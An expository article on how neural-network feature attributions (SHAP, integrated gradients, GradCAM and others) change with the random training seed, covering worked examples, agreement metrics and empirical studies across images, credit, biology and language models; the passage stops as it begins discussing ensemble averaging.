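# How to stabilise feature attributions that depend on a neural network's random initialisation

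## What does it mean for a feature attribution to depend on the random seed?

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The features might be income, savings and age in a model that assesses loan applications, or pixels in an image classifier. Banks use attributions to explain loan rejections to applicants, engineers use them to find errors, and scientists use them to learn which genes or tissue structures are associated with a disease. These uses all assume that the scores reflect something about the model or the data.

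A neural network's attribution scores partly reflect chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and one number, the random seed, fixes both. Training the same network from different seeds produces instances that share the same data, architecture and settings. Two instances can be equally accurate and still give different attributions for the same input, a disagreement called seed instability. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, treat the final weights as the output of a random training procedure applied to random starting weights and a fixed dataset. The attribution depends on the final weights, so it is random too, even when the explanation method is deterministic. Researchers have tried to stabilise attributions by averaging over several trained networks, imitating such ensembles with less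 computation, penalising a network's explanations during training, and combining explanation methods.

### How the common methods compute their scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector whose i-th entry is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction f(x), relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of the features. For images, it is often all black.

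The simplest method is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Its weakness is that it looks only at the immediate surroundings of the input. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, avoids this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

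IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in S have known values. The SHAP value of feature i is

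φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random ordering. The second is what feature i adds once those features are known, so the SHAP value is the feature's average contribution over all orderings. For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to the weight times the feature's deviation from its mean, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

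Three more methods appear repeatedly in the experiments on seeds. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of one input and uses its coefficients as scores. GradCAM uses gradients at a higher layer of an image network to produce a coarse heat map. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added.

Each attribution method has settings that change the scores even without retraining the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-feature example, f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), and each answer is correct for its baseline. A comparison between seeds therefore has to hold the method and its settings constant.

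### An example with two identical inputs

A model with two weights can show how the random seed affects a feature attribution. Suppose a dataset records the same quantity twice, so that x₁ = x₂ = x in every example. The target is 2x and the model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On this data the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 predicts the target perfectly, such as (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0) or (11, −9).

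Gradient descent has to end at one of these pairs. With squared error the loss is m(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², where m is the average of x² over the training examples. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is 2m(w₁ + w₂ − 2), and its derivative with respect to w₂ is exactly the same. A step of size h therefore changes both weights by the same amount:

w₁ ← w₁ − 2hm(w₁ + w₂ − 2)

w₂ ← w₂ − 2hm(w₁ + w₂ − 2)

Call the random starting weights a and b. Subtracting one line from the other shows that w₁ − w₂ stays at a − b throughout training. Adding them shows that the error w₁ + w₂ − 2 shrinks by the factor 1 − 4hm at every step, and so goes to zero as long as h is smaller than 1/(2m). Training ends where the sum is 2 and the difference is still a − b:

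w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2

w₂ = 1 − (a − b)/2

One seed draws the starting weights (0.8, −0.2) and another draws (−0.2, 0.8). Training raises both weights by 0.7 in each case, so instance A ends at (1.5, 0.5) and instance B at (0.5, 1.5). For the input x = 1, both predict 2. The input gradient is (1.5, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same numbers, and so does the linear SHAP formula if the features have mean zero. With all three methods, changing the seed therefore changes which copy of the feature ranks as more important.

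In linear regression generally, gradient descent does not change the part of the starting weights that is "not 'seen' by the data" (*Neural Network Approximation*, 2020). In the example, the data constrain only the sum of the weights, so training leaves their difference unchanged. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) describes this geometrically, with gradient descent converging to the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

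In the linear case, there are two ways to remove or reduce the dependence on the seed. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, here (1, 1), and that a small penalty on the size of the weights brings descent close to the same point from any start. Neither method extends easily to networks with hidden layers. Hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, which is why practitioners draw the initial weights at random. The loss of a deep network can also have many separate minima, so a small penalty does not necessarily single out one.

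The two instances agree on every input that the data can contain, but they are different functions. On the input (1, 0), which never occurs, A outputs 1.5 and B outputs 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan require an attribution method to give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function, however different their weights. The input gradient and integrated gradients both meet this requirement, so when either method gives different scores for two seeds, the two instances must compute different functions. Some other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not meet it, so with them a change of seed could change the attributions even if the function stayed the same.

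Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but the mechanism does not require them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider any two features that can be swapped without changing the data distribution. Exchanging the roles of these features in a trained model leaves its expected loss unchanged but swaps their attributions. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the features is equally likely to produce either version of the model.

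Models that agree on every label can still have different feature attributions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any two-class classifier there is a second one that gives every possible input the same label as the first, but whose gradients match those of an unrelated function everywhere except close to the decision boundary. They shift the unrelated function up or down by a constant within each decision region so that its sign matches the label, which leaves its gradients unchanged.

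### Retraining, changed inputs and random sampling

The literature uses "instability" for three different things, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

Seed instability is the change in an attribution when someone retrains the network from another seed and explains the same input with the same method. Researchers now tend to take it for granted. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes it as a known effect of data shuffling and weight initialisation, and reports checking its own results across several training seeds.

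Instability to input changes concerns a single trained network. A good explanation should not change sharply when the input changes imperceptibly. Sarpong and Commey list the usual formal condition, which is that, for some constant L, the attributions of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. Raw gradients violate this condition in practice, and attackers can exploit this to produce almost any heat map by making tiny changes to an image.

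Sampling instability comes from the explanation method itself and occurs even when the network and the input are fixed. Computing an exact SHAP value requires the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Practical versions therefore sample subsets, and they fill in the features missing from each one with values from a random background set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant called Alice. One run on a fixed model attributes Alice's refusal mainly to savings status, employment history and credit duration. A second run on the same model ranks three different features highest: checking account, existing credit lines and credit history.

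Hwang and colleagues separate the effect of sampling from that of retraining by giving every run two seeds, one for training and model selection and one for the explainer, and varying one while holding the other constant. This check is worthwhile because either source can dominate. Retraining did on their two small datasets, and sampling did on the large one. Drawing more samples reduces the explainer's noise but not the difference between two networks.

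The example with two copies shows that dependence on the seed is separate from sensitivity to the input and from sampling noise. Instance A has the same gradient, (1.5, 0.5), at every input, so small changes to the input don't affect it. The gradient is also exact, so it has no sampling noise, but another seed still reverses the explanation.

### Explaining a model and learning about the data

Whether seed instability is a fault depends on what the reader wants from the attribution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations that should be true to the model from those that should be true to the data.

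Their example of when to explain the model itself is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know how the bank's model treated the application and what would have to change. If the bank runs instance A, the answer is (1.5, 0.5). An average over other instances would describe models that the bank does not use. Instance B yields (0.5, 1.5), and this reflects a real difference between the two models if the attributions are faithful, meaning that they match what the explained model computes.

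Cancer biology is a case where attributions should explain the data rather than the network. A researcher who trains a network to predict how leukaemia cells respond to a drug wants to know which genes matter, and many different models may represent the answer equally well. Woerl and colleagues discuss a similar use, in which classifiers are trained on tissue images to find visual signs of a good or bad prognosis. They treat the starting weights as an extrinsic factor, because the weights influence the heat map but have nothing to do with the disease. In this setting, seed instability is an error. Nothing in the duplicated dataset favours one copy over the other, so a scientist who reports x₁ as the main driver is reporting an effect of the seed.

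Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction between model-level and population-level explanation, where the population is every model that the training procedure might have produced. Some methods can provide only one kind of explanation. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and predictions without access to the model, so it can only be true to the data.

The two purposes can also call for different versions of the same method. SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. The interventional version draws these values independently of the known features, while the observational version draws values that are plausible given the known features. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. They set hypothetical applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the predicted risk fell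 much faster when the features were ranked by their interventional values. In the gene study, they took real expression data for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. The observational values recovered more of the 40.

The observational rule splits the credit equally between the two copies, because knowing either one fixes the other and therefore the prediction. At x = 1, with mean zero, instances A and B both receive (1, 1). This agreement requires the copies to be exact. Suppose instead that the features follow a normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and that two instances again stop at the weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the observational values are (1.05, 0.95) for the first and (0.95, 1.05) for the second. The sizes now nearly agree, but the ranking still flips with the seed.

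### Measuring how far two instances agree

That last case shows why the choice of measure matters. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one mentioned a difference in the top features, typically the top five to ten. Eighteen cared about the order of these features, and nineteen about whether a feature counts for or against the outcome. The study compared different explanation methods on one prediction, but its measures work just as well for one method applied to several instances.

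Suppose two instances of a credit model give these attributions for the same applicant:

| Feature | Instance 1 | Rank | Instance 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Age | 0.15 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Savings | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Loan length | 0.05 | 5 | 0.04 | 5 |

Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-scored features that two attributions have in common. With k = 3, the instances share income and debt, so the agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. Hwang and colleagues use the related Jaccard distance, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list and subtracts the result from one, which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both numbers need to be compared with chance. Two random choices of three features out of five share 60% of their features on average, so an agreement of 0.67 is barely better than chance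 here, but it would be far above chance with a hundred features.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's coefficient, when there are no ties, is 1 − 6Σδ²/(d(d² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and d is the number of features. In the table, four features move by one place and one keeps its place, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The coefficient runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and it weights swaps at the bottom of the list as much as swaps at the top. Rank correlation and top-k agreement each compare two instances at a time, so studies average over pairs. Black and colleagues, for example, compared 24 models in all 276 pairings.

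Woerl and colleagues calculate a signal-to-noise ratio across all instances. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each feature's score, then divide the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For instances A and B of the duplicated dataset, the means are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are (0.5, 0.5), so the ratio is 2. If a single feature scored 3 in one instance and −1 in another, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 2 and the ratio 0.5. When the ratio is below 1, the spread over seeds is larger than the average attribution.

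The flip rate is the chance that two independently trained instances rank a given pair of features in opposite orders. If income outranks debt in 70% of retrainings, a flip occurs when one instance falls in the 70% and the other in the 30%, so the rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The maximum is 0.5, when both orders are equally likely. Caraker and colleagues use the term this way, but Black and colleagues use a similar symbol for how often two models predict different labels.

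These measures can give conflicting results for the same attributions. Instances A and B have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, which seems decent, but a rank correlation of −1. Their top-1 agreement is 0, while their top-2 agreement is 1 because there are only two features. Over many seeds with symmetric starting weights, their flip rate would be 0.5. Hwang and colleagues warn of an "illusion of stability" because distances between score vectors can be small while the top of the list, which people act on, keeps changing.

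### Why a fixed seed is not a solution

The easiest response is to fix one seed. This generally makes a result repeatable on the same software and hardware. A colleague who reruns the code gets (1.5, 0.5) again, which is useful for debugging and audits. Fixing the seed also makes every measure above look perfect, because each one now compares an instance with itself.

Fixing the seed gives no reason to prefer that seed. Black and colleagues class the choice of starting weights as arbitrary, although it affects both predictions and explanations. In the duplicated dataset, the attribution can change even when the seed stays the same. Suppose the seed gives the first column a starting weight of 0.8 and the second −0.2. If an analyst lists the two copies in the opposite order, with the same seed and the same data, the credit of 1.5 moves to the other copy.

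Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which the main reason for a refusal can switch between income and debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated features, when the lender retrains. A lender that fixes the seed can give every applicant a repeatable reason, which may accurately describe the deployed model. But another seed would have produced an equally accurate model with a different reason, so a lender could try several seeds and keep the most convenient explanation.

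## How much do attributions change when only the seed changes, and why?

Different seeds usually give different explanations, which could let a lender try several seeds and pick a convenient explanation. How much the explanations differ depends heavily on the attribution method, the network and the data.

### Image classifiers

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 instances each of three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) on two sets of photographs with ten classes each, CIFAR10 (tiny images) and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). The instances were about equally good. For example, one set of 30 ResNet18 networks reached validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. They computed eight kinds of attribution for validation images and calculated the signal-to-noise ratio over the 30 instances. The table gives the lowest and highest average ratio among the six combinations of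 network and dataset.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity of two instances |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Input gradient | 0.44–0.59 | 0.16–0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.98 | 0.17–0.49 |
| SmoothGrad (on integrated gradients) | 0.47–0.88 | 0.18–0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58–0.74 | 0.25–0.36 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.25 | 0.27–0.61 |
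| GradCAM, top layer | 0.82–3.17 | 0.40–0.91 |

The last column gives a rough cosine similarity for each ratio, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones. If M is the squared length of the mean map and V is the total variance over seeds, the maps of two independently trained instances have an expected inner product of M, and each map has an expected squared length of M + V. Their similarity is therefore about M/(M + V), which equals r²/(1 + r²) for a signal-to-noise ratio r. By this estimate, the input gradients of two equally accurate networks have a similarity of at most about 0.26.

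SHAP does worst, and its lowest value is close to the ratio of 0.18 that pure noise would produce, since the average of 30 unrelated maps still has a length of about 1/√30 of their spread. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which responds closely to the features a particular network uses will also show more of the differences between networks, and they do not conclude that SHAP is a bad method. Random sampling may also cause some of the spread for methods that use it, such as LIME and SmoothGrad.

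Only GradCAM exceeded a ratio of 1. Its coarse maps have few cells, and the gradient passes through few layers. The comparison somewhat favours GradCAM because its standard form sets negative values to zero, and maps without negative values have a sizeable average even when they highlight random places. If every cell held an independent draw from an exponential distribution, the ratio would be 1 even though the maps had no connection to the image. The top-layer result for VGG19 on CIFAR10 (0.82) is below that level, and the result for ResNet101 on Imagenette (3.17) is far above it.

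The example maps differ in ways a reader would notice, not only in the fine speckle that could also produce a low signal-to-noise ratio. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area that one instance highlighted barely overlapped with the area highlighted in the average map. Woerl and colleagues chose such examples by hand because they varied so much, so the examples don't show how often differences this large occur. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images, as on the signal-to-noise ratio.

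Summaries over a whole dataset can be steadier than individual heat maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* scores image regions by their attributions and correlates these scores between models. The main correlations stayed highly stable when the researchers retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 networks from other seeds, even though the underlying heat maps varied.

### Credit, medicine and biology

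Tabular data have fewer features than images, and the features have names, so a change in the highest-scored features is easier to notice. Black and colleagues compared the input gradients of networks that differed only in the seed. As a baseline, they compared the gradients of one network at randomly chosen data points. On the German Credit dataset, changing the seed altered the explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. Two networks shared 27% of their five highest-scored features for the same applicant, while one network's explanations for two different applicants shared 20%.

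Other datasets gave much better agreement. On Adult, which uses census data to predict income, agreement was 83% for the same person and 46% for different people. German Credit has only 700 training examples, against almost 15,000 for Adult, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Size can't be the whole reason, because a dataset of brain recordings with nearly 8,000 training examples did no better than German Credit. Networks trained on it detected seizures with about 97.5% accuracy, but two of them shared just 12% of their top five features, slightly less than the baseline of 14%.

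SHAP values also vary with the seed. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) trained the best configuration for each of three credit and car insurance datasets 100 times. The resulting models, which are about equally accurate and differ only in their seed, form an underspecification set. For 1,000 people per dataset, they compared the Shapley values of every pair of models. They used the same random samples for all models, so identical models would have received identical explanations.

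| Dataset | Top-3 features differ | Top-5 features differ | A top-5 feature changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51% | 67% | 9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 47% | 10% |
| Safe Driver | 43% | 61% | 0.6% |

The first two columns count a disagreement if even one feature differs or has the opposite sign. A change of sign in the top five is rarer but worse. One applicant's payment status in an earlier month was among the five main reasons for the prediction, but it raised the estimated risk in some instances and lowered it in others. The nine figures are for Shapley values that compare a person with a sample of other people. All nine were higher when the researchers used the average person as the reference instead.

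A Rashomon set contains all models of a given class that are about equally accurate, however they were obtained, so it is broader than an underspecification set. Brunet and colleagues approximated this wider variety with the best 36 of 1,224 models of different types and settings. Among these, a top-five feature changed sign in 24% to 55% of comparisons, compared with at most 10% in the table. Retraining from another seed therefore produces only part of the disagreement possible among equally good models.

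In the most recent of these studies, *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise influenza infections in human lung cells. "Multi-omics" means that the inputs combine several types of molecule, in this case proteins, lipids and metabolites. The datasets had only 60 and 120 samples, so every training step could use all the data. Data order therefore had no effect, and the only remaining sources of randomness were the starting weights and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

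Even so, the rankings varied widely. Of the 351 molecules, the eight with the best average rank were sometimes in the top 1% and sometimes near the middle. Others ranked very low in most runs but occasionally came near the top, so a researcher who trained only one network might have reported one of them as a driver of infection. Claborne and colleagues had already averaged the absolute SHAP values over all samples, but averaging over a dataset, which worked for the image regions, did not stabilise this ranking.

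The disagreement could not be detected from prediction quality. On the easier task, telling infected from uninfected cells, every network separated the two classes perfectly on the held-out samples. The researchers also checked whether the networks were relying on different molecules from the same biological pathway, which would make the disagreement fairly harmless. They mapped the rankings to the pathways and functions in a standard database, and the runs tended to disagree about the top ten of these too. This part of the study also varied the layer sizes, so the seed may not account for all of the disagreement.

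### Retraining or the explainer's own randomness?

Two further studies varied one source of randomness at a time to separate seed instability from sampling instability.

In the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) used recurrent networks to predict from students' clicks whether they would pass an online course. The explanation method searches for small changes to a student's behaviour that would change the prediction, and scores each feature based on those changes. For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks from different seeds and explained each network's predictions for 100 students. Swamy then reran only the explainer on the best network, using five seeds.

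Changing the network's seed made the scores vary widely, while changing the explainer's seed made little difference, and almost none in two of the courses. The five networks had similar accuracies, averaging between 93% and 98% depending on the course. In a signal processing course, one network gave the time spent on videos in week 10 a score of 0.00, and another gave it 0.34, which placed it among the most important features. The network's seed could therefore determine whether a teacher discusses the videos with a student.

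Caraker and colleagues ran a similar test on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They trained 20 small networks and ranked the features by SHAP values. A pair counted as unstable if more than 10% of the networks ranked its two features in the less common order, and 87% of the pairs were unstable. For comparison, they computed SHAP values 20 times for one fixed network, each time with a new random background sample of 50 cases, and 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 background cases, the share fell to 4%.

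The pair that most interested Caraker and colleagues, two closely related measurements of tumour size, had a flip rate of 40% across the networks but never flipped when only the background sample changed. The 87% figure probably overstates the seed's effect, because each network also had its own split of the data into training and test sets. When they held the data constant in a separate test with boosted decision trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. With a reduction of that size, retraining would still cause much more instability than changing the background sample.

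These two results come from fairly small models and datasets. On larger ones sampling can dominate, as it did for Hwang and colleagues.

### Fine-tuned language models

Language models usually start from a shared set of pretrained weights, which practitioners fine-tune, or train further, on a specific task. During fine-tuning, the seed controls only the order of the new data, the dropout and the starting weights of the small output layer. Models fine-tuned with different seeds should therefore differ less from one another than networks trained from scratch.

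A test by Caraker and colleagues fits this expectation. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on 2,000 film-review sentences. They scored each token (a word or part of a word) by the average attention it received from the rest of the sentence. In ten test sentences, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and the rank correlation between instances averaged 0.96. Three passes through the training data gave the same 14.5% as one. The pair "not" and "bad" was among the unstable ones, with a flip rate of 40%.

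Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from attention scores, which are part of a network's internal computation and do not measure how much a token contributes to the output. They also added random noise to the attention weights, which made 88% of the pairs unstable. That noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so the result shows how fragile the scores are but does not show how much a new seed would change them.

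More recent work uses proper attribution methods and more instances. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies each of RoBERTa-base, for English, and CamemBERT-base, for French. To rule out two other explanations for any disagreement, the study keeps only models whose accuracies do not differ significantly and only texts that all of these models label the same way. It then scores every token with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling. Its central point is that sensitivity to the seed depends on the context, the class and the task, so a single figure for "language models" would mean little.

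How much attributions change between seeds also depends on the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined the biases of attribution methods, such as favouring certain words or positions, in language models fine-tuned from ten seeds, and found that some methods were more consistent across seeds than others. Such consistency doesn't necessarily make a method better, because a method that always favoured the first word of a sentence would agree perfectly across seeds, whatever the networks had learned.

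None of these experiments repeated the pretraining. Models pretrained from different seeds would not share a starting point, and their attributions could differ much more.

### Accuracy leaves the gradient largely free

Training adjusts a network's outputs at the training examples. Attributions depend on how the output changes around those examples, and accuracy constrains this only weakly. The theorem of Black and colleagues from the previous section shows how weak the constraint can be. Its exact statement is as follows. Let H(x) = sign h(x) be a classifier with the two labels +1 and −1, and let g be any function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. Then for every ε > 0 there is another classifier Ĥ(x) = sign ĥ(x) with two properties:

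Ĥ(x) = H(x) for every input x

∇ĥ(x) = ∇g(x) wherever x is more than ε/2 away from the decision boundary of H

The proof shifts g by a constant on each side of the boundary. With a small constant c > 0, set

ĥ(x) = g(x) − inf g + c, where H(x) = +1

ĥ(x) = g(x) − sup g − c, where H(x) = −1

The first expression is never below c and the second is never above −c, so all the labels are right. However, the two pieces do not meet at the boundary. To join them, Black and colleagues multiply ĥ by 2d(x)/ε within ε/2 of the boundary, where d(x) is the distance to the boundary. This factor shrinks to zero at the boundary and is positive everywhere else, so it preserves the labels.

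Suppose a classifier has a single input x and labels positive numbers +1, and let g(x) = sin(10x). Just to the right of zero, the new classifier computes sin(10x) + 1 + c. Its label there is always +1, but its slope, 10cos(10x), changes sign every 0.31 units. Two people with almost the same x could get the same decision but gradients of opposite sign, so x would appear to count in favour of one and against the other.

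The theorem concerns labels, whereas networks usually learn probabilities. A network whose probabilities rose and fell like this sine wave would normally have a higher loss, so training discourages the extreme cases. But the loss depends on a finite number of examples, and real data vary in only some of the possible directions, so the network's slope in the other directions has no effect on the loss. The two identical inputs in the previous section are the simplest case, because one copy never changes without the other in the data.

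### Correlated inputs

Inputs that are merely similar also leave a network some freedom. Brunet and colleagues calculated how much for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength α on the squared weights. They asked how far the weight of feature k can move from its best value before the loss rises by more than ε. For a feature that is independent of the others and has a mean square of vₖ, the answer is

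√( ε / (vₖ + α) )

The distance grows when the feature is correlated with another one. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and without a penalty, it works out as

√( ε / (1 − ρ²) )

Suppose the best weight is 0.10 and a rise in loss of 0.001 is too small to matter. If the features are uncorrelated, the weight can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.13. With a correlation of 0.9, the range is 0.03 to 0.17, and with 0.99 it is −0.12 to 0.32. At 0.99, the feature can therefore raise the prediction in one model and lower it in another that is practically as good, and its Shapley value changes sign with the weight.

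Equal accuracy permits this range, but a linear model with imperfectly correlated inputs would eventually reach the single best point from any start, though this can take a long time. In the example, a gradient step of size h multiplies the error in the sum of the two weights by 1 − 2h(1 + ρ) and the error in their difference by 1 − 2h(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and h = 0.1, these factors are 0.602 and 0.998. After 100 steps, the error in the sum is almost zero, but 82% of the error in the difference remains. The model already predicts well by then, so an engineer who stops training when the accuracy levels off will keep most of the difference that came from the seed.

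Correlated features rarely swap ranks between seeds unless they are also similarly important. Caraker and colleagues quantify this using Δ, the gap between two features' average scores, and σ, the standard deviation over seeds of the difference between their scores. If this difference follows a normal distribution, the share of models with the less common order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That share is 16% when the gap is one standard deviation and 40% when it is a quarter of one. In their tests with boosted trees, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped ranks only 2% of the time. On a set of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

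### Many good solutions, and small differences that grow

A deep network's loss has many separate low points. Some differ in their weights but compute the same function, as when two hidden units are exchanged along with their connections. Others compute different functions, and Black and colleagues suggest that some of these represent different rationales, meaning different combinations of features that lead to equally good predictions.

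When many subsets of the inputs contain enough information for a prediction, the starting weights can influence which subset a network comes to rely on. There is a hint of this in the biological data. Claborne and colleagues took the top 10% of molecules from each of their networks and gave only those to a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Although the networks' rankings varied, the forest separated infected from uninfected cells almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.98 or more on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

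To see which properties of a network affect how much attributions change with the seed, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 instances of each of many small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks had one to four layers and 4 to 128 filters, with the nonlinear parts switched on or off.

- Wider networks had higher signal-to-noise ratios, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. This is what one would expect if a wide layer averages over many randomly started paths.
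- Each added layer lowered the ratio.
- Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding either of the two common kinds, ReLU units or max-pooling, lowered the ratio sharply.

The simplest networks without nonlinear parts, which can compute only linear functions, were by far the most stable. They still had some noise, presumably because training stopped slightly short of the best solution. In larger networks, replacing ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth function did not solve the problem, and neither did a different normalisation method (0.702 against 0.694). Woerl and colleagues could not determine whether instances settle in different low points of the loss or whether training amplifies tiny numerical differences, as their results fit both explanations.

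Black and colleagues also provide some evidence that training amplifies small disturbances. They kept the seed fixed and retrained networks after removing a single training example. On German Credit, two such networks shared only 49% of their top five features for the same applicant. One example in several hundred carries little information about credit risk, so most of this change must come from amplification during training.

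The order of the data also affects attributions. Woerl and colleagues trained a set of ResNet18 networks from identical starting weights, so that mainly the random choice of batches differed. The signal-to-noise ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830, and the attribution maps still highlighted different places.

These two ratios give a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. If the total variance over seeds is 1 and B is the part due to the starting weights, then with varying starts the squared ratio gives the common signal, M = 0.694² ≈ 0.48. When all instances share a start, B moves from the noise to the common signal, so (M + B)/(1 − B) = 0.830² ≈ 0.69. This gives B ≈ 0.12, so by this estimate the starting weights alone account for only about an eighth of the variance. The rest depends on the order of the data, either alone or in combination with the start. The estimate rests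 on one architecture and on ratios averaged over images. It also doesn't hold for every network, because the infection networks had no random data order and were still unstable. But it suggests that giving every instance the same starting weights would leave most of the instability.

### Predictions can agree when explanations do not

Brunet and colleagues tested whether explanations are unstable mainly where networks trained with different seeds also disagree about the prediction. If so, unstable explanations would be easy to spot, because many teams already train several networks to find uncertain predictions and could treat the explanations of those cases with caution.

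They measured disagreement in predictions by epistemic uncertainty, the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. With H for the entropy of a predicted probability, it is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If one model predicts 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both predict 0.5, the uncertainty is zero because their predictions are the same. For each of the 1,000 people per dataset, the researchers compared this uncertainty with the share of top-five features that two models had in common with the same sign.

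Prediction uncertainty and explanation stability were practically unrelated on two of the three datasets, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations tended to be less stable for people with uncertain predictions, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58. Decisions were far more stable than explanations. With a threshold that accepts half of all applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of decisions, while their top three features differed in more than 35% of cases in every experiment.

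Networks that make nearly the same prediction can have different gradients, because a prediction depends on the function's value at a point and a gradient depends on its slope there. Brunet and colleagues trained small networks on two-dimensional data, all with a validation accuracy between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some points the networks predicted nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between how well their networks classified an image and how stable its gradients were. If ten retrained models all reject the same applicant, the lender still has to compare their attributions to find out whether they point to the same reason.

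## Does averaging over independently trained networks make attributions stable?

A lender who has trained several networks to compare their attributions can also average those attributions. Averaging makes the attributions more stable at a predictable rate, so the lender can calculate how many networks are needed for a given level of agreement. That number ranges from a handful to more than a hundred, depending on the attribution method and how close the features are in importance.

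### The procedure

1. Train M instances on the same data with the same architecture and settings, each from its own random seed.
2. Choose an attribution method and keep its settings, such as the baseline or the background data, the same for all instances.
3. Choose one output to explain, such as the score for "reject", and use it even for instances that would accept the applicant.
4. Compute the attribution of every instance for the same input.
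5. Average the scores feature by feature, and keep the standard deviation of each score as a record of the disagreement.

The choice of output in step 3 affects the result. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Woerl and colleagues compute attributions for the logits rather than the probabilities, because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

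### Which model does the averaged attribution explain?

Let F be the model that outputs the average of the M instances:

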